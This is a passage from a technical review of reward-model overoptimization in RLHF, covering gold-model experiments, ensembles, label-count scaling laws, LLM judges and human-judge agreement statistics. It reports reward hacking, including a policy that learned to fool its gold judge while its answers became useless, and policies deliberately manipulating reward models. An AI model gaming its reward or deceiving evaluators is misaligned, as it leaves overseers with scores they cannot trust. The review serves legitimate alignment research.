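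Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes outputs into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data. The proxy learns to reward length, and the policy's answers grow past the point where extra length helps. The team had seen this in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

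In the paper's interpretation, regressional Goodhart makes the coefficient a smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and extremal Goodhart accounts for most of b. That would explain why b fell as proxies grew, since a larger proxy may cope better with unfamiliar answers. But the claim about a assumes that proxy scores rise linearly with d, and the paper reports that a straight line fitted them poorly.

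The variance formula also requires the errors to be normal, or else small and bounded. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than outputs of extremely high quality. It shows that among the top-scoring outputs, a higher proxy score then goes with a lower true score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also traces the harm to the relative thickness of these tails. Occasional huge errors could therefore make gold scores fall without any change in the relationship between proxy and goal, and the curves alone can't rule this out. On LessWrong, a commenter doubted that the effects separate so neatly into two coefficients, and Gao agreed that only part of regressional Goodhart separates this way.

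The other two categories play a smaller role. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to look much like regressional Goodhart in their curves. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends, as a policy would if it deliberately manipulated its reward model.

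The distinction between regressional and extremal errors matters for what a researcher can do about them. If a proxy fails because the policy's answers have become unfamiliar, one remedy is to label some of the new answers and train a new proxy on them. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. Each round adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and k of these make

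R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Retraining therefore adds b × d × log k to the gold score. It reduces the loss due to b but leaves a unchanged. Gao and colleagues derived this from their law under two untested assumptions, that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because log k grows without limit.

Bai and colleagues had already tried a form of retraining with human labels. They trained two policies, using about 44,000 comparisons for each. The first used only comparisons from their original data. The second used equal parts original data, comparisons of best-of-n outputs and comparisons of outputs from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports the idea that fresh labels help, but it doesn't test the size of the gain that the formula predicts.

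### Limits of a gold model as the truth

Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out the gap between labels and what people actually want. They wrote on LessWrong that this gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective for an AI system.

A riddle in the paper's appendix, which asks what is full of holes but still holds water, illustrates the problem. At n = 10, the proxy's top-scoring answer was the correct one, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a confused description of a tornado with a gold score of −0.34, which looks like ordinary overoptimization. At n = 30,000, however, the top answer was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, so by the experiment's own standard it was better than the sponge. One riddle is little evidence about averages over many prompts, but it shows that a policy can improve its gold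 score by getting an answer wrong.

The gold model and the proxies may also share mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to people. All of their reward models used the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. If both models overrate confident nonsense, a policy can produce more of it without lowering its gold score. Human raters who noticed the nonsense would see overoptimization earlier than the gold model's curve suggests.

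Finally, Gao and colleagues didn't think their policies were capable of adversarial Goodhart, in which a model manipulates the proxy on purpose, and they warned that the laws might break down for models that are. The largest policy had 6 billion parameters and belonged to the GPT-3 generation. Language models have become far more capable since then, so extrapolating the laws to current ones is risky.

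The team also did nearly all their work with one set of prompts, although the curves looked similar for WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web.

### Curves that people had labeled

Before 2023, the closest human-labeled equivalent was Stiennon and colleagues' overoptimization experiment. Labelers' approval rose and then fell, as the gold score did in the 2022 study. At 250 nats, the policy's summaries were bizarre. For a post about a broken fridge, one began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The policy used almost the same phrases for posts about a roommate's rent and an employee watching Netflix. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the summaries still conveyed the gist of the posts, so the reward model was presumably responding to something real.

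The position of the peak is less certain. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before true quality began to fall. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies, whose summaries labelers preferred to human-written ones, were at 14 and 18 nats. They had used later reward models trained on more data, which would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that better proxies allow more optimization. But OpenAI's figure comes from a different setup, so the comparison is only suggestive.

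Labelers also judged best-of-n summaries, with n as high as 2,048, or 6.6 nats. One of the proxies was ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, for summaries chosen by ROUGE than for those chosen by the reward models. So whether people or a gold model judge the results, a worse proxy can be optimized less before quality falls.

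The same paper briefly reports that when best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labelers found their summaries similar in quality, even though reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from its starting point. In 2022, Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in gold scores.

These agreements concern the direction of effects. Stiennon and colleagues didn't fit a formula to their labelers' choices, and they had too few comparisons at high KL to tell whether quality falls with d² or d log d. Nobody had measured a and b for people, though the AlpacaFarm project added a human-labeled curve for general instructions in 2023.

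Bai and colleagues first looked for overoptimization without any new human labels. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized policies against one of the two models. The models gave similar scores early in policy training, but later the model not used for optimization gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. This second model took the place of human raters, and Bai and colleagues acknowledged that it might fail in the same ways as the first.

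They then asked crowdworkers to chat with versions of the policy saved at different points in training and choose between two replies at every turn. The crowdworkers' ratings improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model had predicted. Overoptimization explains at most part of the difference, because the predictions were based on single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies being tested. When Bai and colleagues had the reward model score the crowdworkers' own conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. A gold model avoids this problem because it scores the same answers as the proxy, but it doesn't test how the policy behaves in a conversation shaped by its own earlier replies.

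## Later gold-model experiments on noise, data, judges and exploration

Gao and colleagues worked with OpenAI's private models, but any researcher with a good open reward model can repeat their design. Several groups have since used the design to study other questions. Each group chose its own gold model, and some of their findings depend heavily on that choice.

### Ensembles, and why the gold model should be large

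Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, asked whether several proxies together resist overoptimization better than one. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They chose a much larger gold model so that the proxies couldn't fully capture its preferences, just as proxies presumably can't fully capture complex human preferences. With enough labels, a proxy as large as the gold model might learn to copy it almost exactly, leaving little overoptimization to study.

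They trained five copies of a proxy on the same labels with different random seeds, and tried three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose four copies give a nonsensical answer a score of 0 and the fifth wrongly gives it 6. The average is 1.2, so the policy still gains by writing nonsense. The lowest score is 0, which removes that incentive. The variance is 5.76, so with a multiple of 0.5 the third method gives −1.68, and the policy learns to avoid answers that the copies disagree about.

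Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization in best-of-n, even at n = 12,500, when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, these rules prevented a fall in gold score only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, and that penalty made the final policy noticeably worse.

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels wrong, because human annotators typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons. Simple averaging prevented overoptimization in best-of-n with clean labels but not with noisy ones. Experiments using only a perfectly consistent gold model would not have shown this failure. However, a 25% error rate is somewhat high. Two raters who are each independently wrong 25% of the time agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of comparisons, while raters who agree 75% of the time would each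 have an error rate of about 15%.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results for ensembles of reward models trained on human labels. Ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. For instance, policies tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and the ensemble kept rewarding those formats. A gold-model experiment would miss this failure if the gold model also overrated formulaic answers.

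To find out where shared errors come from, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the same language model five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. Reward models overrated the outputs that others from the same pretraining run scored highest, while those from other runs gave these outputs significantly lower scores. Ensembles with members from different runs worked better than ensembles from a single run. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained model. So did the two reward models that Bai and colleagues had used to check each other, and Eisenstein and colleagues think that check may have understated the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement among judges exposes errors peculiar to one judge but not errors they all make.

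### How the gain grows with the number of labels

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias at MIT, gives a law that includes the number of preference labels. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the KL divergence, in nats, that the policy may use. The gain in gold score then grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Whichever is smaller, log M or K, limits the gain. The exact upper bound is

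gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold scores, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When p is small, a label collected for one prompt seldom helps with another.

The proof treats alignment as picking a good answer from a long list, where the gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of n such draws is, on average, about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and picking it uses roughly log n nats of KL divergence. A divergence of K nats therefore gives a gain of about σ√(2K). To show that no other policy does better, Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

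The data limits the policy because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so even an ideal policy can't do better on average than the best of those 2pM, which is about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

The paper also shows that a policy can come close to this bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers uses all M comparisons and gives the complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K relevant answers at random and picks the highest-ranked one. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain falls short of the upper bound by a factor of about √2 when M is very large and the number of labels limits the gain. With noisy labels, one can rank the answers by how many of their comparisons they win. The errors average out as M grows because each answer takes part in more comparisons.

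For example, suppose σ = 1 and one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt (p = 0.01).

| Comparisons (M) | Useful KL divergence, log(1 + 2pM) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 nats | 2.87 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.58 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.17 |

With ten times as many labels, it is worth moving the policy only 2.3 nats further from its starting point, and the extra gain shrinks with each tenfold increase. With 3,000 comparisons, moving the policy more than 4.1 nats can't raise the bound any further. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend setting K in proportion to log(pM).

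The theory doesn't account for the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. In the proof, the proxy is the best estimate that the labels allow, so the expected proxy and gold scores are equal, and a larger K can't lower the expected gold score. Real proxies are worse estimates, so the law is best read as describing how high the gold score can get, not what happens after the peak.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the resulting 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score on new prompts. They then fitted a + b√(log M) to ten such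 peaks. Because a and b were free, the fit tests the shape of the curve but not the constants in the theorem.

For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks. A formula in √M explained 80.3% and one in M explained 57.1%, so returns clearly diminish faster than √M would imply. But a formula in log M explained 99.0%, almost as much as the original. The two fit similarly because log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range its square root plotted against log M is nearly a straight line. If the two formulas agree at both ends, they differ in the middle by about 4% of the total rise. With the larger proxies and clean labels, the original formula beat log M in statistical tests, though the advantage was small.

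For the noisy version, the team sampled each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. The fits then explained 94.7–96.3% of the variance. The abstract's higher figure of 97–99% covers only the noiseless runs. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted slightly better than the law. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more data before the predicted shape emerges. They may be right, but then many human datasets would be too small for the law to apply cleanly, because 300,000 comparisons is already more than four times the size of Stiennon and colleagues' human dataset.

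The team varied M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The curve may therefore partly reflect the benefit of more varied prompts. A human dataset of the same size would usually cover far more prompts and might follow a different curve.

The evaluation required gold scores for just over a million answers (128 × 8,192), which would take a person about 17,000 hours at one minute per answer. The team also simulated reinforcement learning without training a policy, by giving more weight to answers with high proxy scores, and found much the same curve. They left tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

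### Accurate judges that train worse policies

The proxy can also be an LLM judge that picks the better of two answers, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning usually makes these judges more accurate, so it might also make them better for training models.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this with short stories. To make their gold judge, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The votes are a substitute for a direct comparison, since few voters would have read both stories intending to choose between them.

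The gold judge then labeled more pairs of Reddit stories, and the team used those labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained a direct judge to imitate the gold labels and output only a verdict. They also trained a reasoning judge, which generated reasoning before its verdict, using reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts matching the gold label. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size.

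The team then trained a policy with each judge using online DPO, a method that learns from comparisons without a numerical reward. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders to reduce bias towards the first one. Unless the two verdicts cancelled out, an update made the preferred story more probable relative to the other. The gold judge compared stories from different policies and stages of training, and the team converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred.

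The direct judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons; only the smallest policy did better with a reasoning judge. Across all eight, policies trained with the direct judge led by an average of 126 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. The reported uncertainty intervals excluded zero in five of the eight cases, but they did not include the variation from retraining with a new random seed.

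Closer agreement with the gold judge also did not mean better training when checkpoints of a single reasoning judge were compared. The judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint produced the better policy.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories may overstate its accuracy during training, because the policy soon writes stories unlike those in the set. Accuracy also doesn't show which pairs the judge gets wrong. If the judge always prefers a certain kind of ending, the policy learns to write that ending. Raychev and colleagues show mathematically that two judges with the same error rate can push the policy in different directions, but they didn't measure whether this explains their results.

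Policies trained with larger direct judges performed better, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, and larger policies also peaked sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps and the 4-billion-parameter one after about 320, while the smaller policies were near their best when the record ended at 460. Policy size hardly affected the timing of the peak in the 2022 study, but Gao and colleagues measured distance in KL divergence rather than steps, and a larger policy may simply move further in each step.

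The direct judges' advantage may come partly from the choice of gold judge. The gold judge was also a direct judge, because reasoning through its many verdicts would have taken too much compute, and it belonged to the same model family as the proxies. On stories unlike its training data, it may judge as the original Qwen3 model would, and direct proxies may do the same. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. The winning stories give it some support. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a direct judge's best policy had the same opening line.

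The team did try another judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on 80 pairs of stories from two settings. It preferred the direct judge's policy in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%), 17 of 40 in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other. Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, which is fair on the question of which policy is better, but it does suggest that the gold judge exaggerated the difference. The gold judge's ratings for those two settings imply about 60 wins out of 80, and even the low ends of their uncertainty intervals imply about 50. However, the two judges used different instructions, and the second was also a direct judge from the Qwen3 family, so it was not a very independent check.

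*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) got nearly the opposite result with a different gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Policies trained by direct judges overoptimized badly, whatever the judge's size, while those trained by reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters kept improving by the gold judge's standard.

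However, when Liu and colleagues read a hundred outputs from one of the successful policies, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and learned to write text that fooled the gold judge. The gold score rose throughout training while the answers became useless, so nobody could have detected the problem from the score curve. The same policy also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

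The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Liu and colleagues' successful reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its verdicts. When the team trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies trained with those judges overoptimized in the usual way. Yet the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well under both kinds of training (0.86 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect). A 14-billion-parameter direct judge reached 0.88, but the policy trained with it was still bad.

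In both studies, a judge's agreement on a fixed dataset was a poor guide to how well it trained a policy. It is much less clear which kind of judge trains better. The best proxies were direct judges when the gold judge was direct, and judges that had copied the gold judge's reasoning when it reasoned. Neither result therefore shows which kind to use with human preferences.

### Choosing which labels to ask for

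In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind claim very large savings in the number of labels that RLHF needs. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with labels from a "human feedback simulator", a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator scores two responses and chooses between them at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

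In the usual procedure, which the paper calls offline RLHF, all the labels are for answers from the starting policy. The new algorithm updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, so later labels are for answers from the improved policy.

Earlier algorithms of this sort tended to collapse after a while. Each update raises or lowers the policy's probability of giving an answer in proportion to p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimated probability that the answer beats its rival. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to this signal. If p is 0.7 and the nudge is 0.05, the signal is 0.25 instead of 0.20 for the better answer and −0.15 instead of −0.20 for the worse one. The nudge prevented the collapse. A lower learning rate also prevented it, but reduced the win rate. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the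 nudge works.

The algorithm also selects which pairs of answers to have labeled. The reward model has 100 small networks attached, each of which makes its own estimate of p, and differences between the estimates show where the model is uncertain. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair whose 100 estimates vary most. If half the networks estimate 0.9 and half estimate 0.1, the variance is 0.16 and a label will contradict one half. If they all estimate 0.5, the variance is zero. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second the networks all rate the answers as equally good, so a label would add little information. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for the sentiment of a passage. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

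The full algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000, a measured tenfold reduction. An earlier study from the same line of work, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), also used a simulator. It found that choosing informative pairs improved the reward model, but it didn't update the language model.

The paper's headline figure, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. The team fitted the win rate after n labels with

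w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b take different values for each algorithm. By these curves, a million labels with the new algorithm would do as much as a billion with offline RLHF. The offline measurements stop at 200,000 labels, so the billion is 5,000 times beyond the data.

The estimated saving is sensitive to r, the new algorithm's b divided by the offline algorithm's. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to n^(r−1). For it to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, r must be about 2.2. If r were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula assumes that every policy eventually wins 100% of comparisons with the starting model, which may never happen with people who disagree about what they want.

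In these experiments, the simulator labeled the answers and calculated the trained policies' win rates. People contributed only the feedback used earlier to train the simulator. The team developed all its algorithms by trial and error in this setup, so the algorithms may work better with the simulator than with human raters.

The simulated rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models, so its choices follow patterns too complex for them to reproduce. Human choices may also be too complex for language models to reproduce, so Asghari and colleagues think the savings are more likely to carry over to human raters. Coste and colleagues make the same argument for using a large gold model, and it's a reasonable precaution against an experiment that is too easy. But the simulator may be hard to predict in different ways than people are.

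The simulator is probably too convenient in one respect, because its randomness follows exactly the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes. The algorithm therefore starts with a correct description of how its rater makes mistakes, which it wouldn't have with people. If two groups of raters have opposite preferences, the networks could in principle keep disagreeing about the same pairs, and the algorithm could use labels on a question with no single answer. But people may find the informative pairs in the paper's examples easier to judge than two versions of the same sentence, because those pairs differ in meaning.

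The algorithm would be hard to run with human raters because it needs new labels after every 64 comparisons, while Lambert describes vendors who deliver them once a week. The paper also tests a version of RLHF that restarts training after every 25,600 comparisons, which would fit a weekly schedule better. This version did better than offline RLHF but not as well as the full algorithm.

### How the designs differ

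| Experiment | Gold model and proxies | Size ratio | Model families | Labels | Scores the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles (2023) | 7B; 7M–1.3B | 5 to 1,000 | Different | Higher gold score wins; repeated with 25% wrong | The gold model |
| Number of labels (2026) | 70B; 0.6B–4B | 18 to 117 | Different | Higher gold score wins; repeated with Bradley-Terry sampling | The gold model |
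| Reasoning judges (2026) | 32B; 0.6B–14B | 2 to 53 | Same | The gold judge's verdict | The gold model; another judge on 80 pairs |
| Exploration (2026) | Gemini 1.5 Pro; 9B | Unknown, as Google hasn't published Gemini's size | Related, both from Google | Bradley-Terry sampling | The gold model |

A small size ratio between the gold model and the proxy matters most when they also belong to the same family. Raychev and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judges were nearly half the size of their gold judge and began from a very similar model. Larger judges may have done better partly because they are better at copying this particular gold judge. No judge model is a smaller version of a human rater, so the benefit of larger judges could be less with human labels. The experiments on ensembles and on the number of labels avoid this problem because their gold model and proxies come from different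 families.

Labels that always favor the higher score show which of two answers is better, even when they are nearly tied, but not by how much. Sampled labels indicate the size of the difference indirectly, because a clearly better answer wins more often than a slightly better one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that standard reward-model training determines only the order of answers and doesn't guarantee that the proxy's scores are close to the gold scores. It recommends recording how strongly raters prefer one answer.

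Bradley-Terry sampling also puts most of the errors on pairs of similar quality, where Li and colleagues found that errors did less harm. This may explain why changing a third of the labels didn't alter the shape of the curve for the number of labels, while flipping a quarter at random made simple averaging fail in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

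In all four papers, the model that supplied the labels also scored the main results. This matters less if two methods pick up the gold model's quirks equally, but an algorithm that learns faster from the gold model's labels will presumably learn its quirks faster too. Raychev and colleagues looked for this with only 80 extra comparisons, which were enough to cast doubt on the size of the main effect. People could make that many comparisons in under ten hours at seven minutes each, but none of the four papers reports such a check.

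## How closely language-model judges agree with human raters

Researchers who use an LLM judge in place of people usually say that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The claim comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, had chatbots answer them, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on which answer was better. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with both groups of voters more than 80% of the time, which was also how often people agreed with each other.

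The same paper documented several biases. It measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart.

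To test whether judges favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 both preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two. The evidence for self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a 25% higher win rate. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to settle the question.

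Researchers can easily deal with position bias by asking the judge for a verdict with the answers in each order and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. Swapping the order does not remove the other two biases, so a training method that makes answers longer could gain a small advantage in every comparison.

### What the agreement figures measure

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a judge each check 100 summaries for factual errors:

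| | Judge finds no error | Judge finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| Person finds no error | 89 | 5 |
| Person finds an error | 5 | 1 |

The judge model and the human rater agreed on 90 of the 100 summaries. But the judge caught only one of the six summaries in which the rater found an error, and a judge that approved every summary would have agreed with the rater on 94.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect by chance, then

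κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance agreement, p_e, is how often two raters would agree if they gave each answer as often as these two did, but at random. Each rater answered "no error" 94% of the time, so p_e = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, and kappa is 0.013 / 0.113, or 0.11. The judge that approves everything would get a kappa of 0, which means it agrees no more often than chance.

The problem is milder for preference labels. If the order of the two answers is random, each position wins about half the time, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 2p_o − 1. An agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.6. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators agreed with people 65% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.3.

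For numerical scores, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so a judge that marks everything one point too low can have a perfect correlation with people and never once give the same score. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order. With n items, no ties, and a difference d between the two ranks of each item, it is

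1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

If a judge swaps the top two of four policies and ranks the other two correctly, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

How much a judge's errors matter depends on what the researcher is ranking. A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank methods correctly, because its random errors average out over thousands of answers.

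### How far people agree with each other

A judge can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other, although human-human agreement is often called the ceiling. The labelers hired by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, each labeler picked the better answer about 84% of the time, so a judge that was always right would agree with a single labeler about 84% of the time. A judge that agrees with labelers 73% of the time is about as good as one more labeler.

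Judges sometimes disagree with a human label because the label is wrong. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the preference labels that Bai and colleagues published in 2022 with the scores of eight leading reward models. For about 26% of the labels, at most three of the eight models agreed with the human choice. Three people then relabeled a sample. Of the original labels that these annotators rejected and no reward model agreed with, 64% were plain mistakes. For instance, one user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original labeler preferred the reply that suggested board games.

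The 26% isn't a human error rate, because reward models can make the same mistakes and some of the disputed questions were matters of taste. Agreement among the new annotators was only fair to moderate by the usual interpretation of kappa.

### A test for replacing a rater

A researcher using these statistics still has to decide how much agreement is enough, such as whether a kappa of 0.5 is acceptable. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a pass-or-fail test that needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

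1. Leave out one person. For each item, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
2. The judge wins the item if its share is at least as high as the person's, and the person wins it if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. If the shares are equal, both win.
3. Test whether the judge's fraction of wins is significantly greater than the person's fraction minus a margin ε. The margin allows for the higher cost of human labels. It is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
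4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose Ana and Ben prefer answer X, Carl prefers Y, and the judge picks X. When Carl is left out, the judge agrees with both remaining raters and Carl agrees with neither, so the judge wins. When Ana is left out, she and the judge both agree with Ben but not Carl, so both win. A judge that always picked the majority's answer would win every item.

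The margin is wide enough that, given enough items, a judge that wins 75% of them can beat an expert who wins 90%. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price. The margin is largest for experts, whose judgment is presumably the hardest to match.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, none passed on the expert votes from MT-Bench, the data behind the original claim that judges match people. In a version of the data that counts a tie as a third possible answer, the best model, GPT-4o, agreed with the majority on 68% of comparisons. The experts agreed with each other on 66%, which is lower than the 2023 headline figure. This is weak evidence against the judges because the data covered 120 comparisons with about two experts on each, so leaving one out usually left a single person to compare with.

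A second difficulty is that the test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in large preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and measures how agreement changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for more than two raters. The judge passes if the team can be confident that disagreement rises by less than 10%.

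Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, model judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. On a dataset about loneliness, human raters agreed almost perfectly (an alpha of 0.90), and replacing one label in three with any model's label lowered alpha to 0.61 or less.

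The test's allowance grows with disagreement among human raters, and in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha, which measures their agreement, fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human raters reach an alpha of at least 0.2. Most of the datasets in which people compared generated outputs fell below that threshold, which limits the test's use for alignment experiments. A pass also applies only to a panel in which the judge supplies one label in three. In a gold-model experiment the judge supplies every label, so human raters cannot outvote its mistakes.

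Judges do much better when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three trained annotators scored 1,994 answers to factual questions against a reference answer. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.80. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 27 of those also had a kappa in or above the human range. The other nine had a kappa below it, as one would expect from judges that rank answers correctly but score them too harshly or too leniently. The highest kappa was 0.81. Larger models weren't always better, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (0.81) did slightly better than one with 405 billion (0.79). Han and colleagues calculated the width of the human range from only three pairs of annotators, so models near its edge could easily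 have fallen on the other side.

### Which people the judge agrees with

A judge's measured agreement with humans depends on which people did the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the dataset keeps the two panels' ratings separate. Narayanan had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rate the same summaries. The ranges below cover the four qualities.

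| Compared ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge and the experts' average | 0.43–0.61 |
| Judge and the crowdworkers' average | 0.03–0.07 |
| Experts' average and the crowdworkers' average | 0.01–0.07 |
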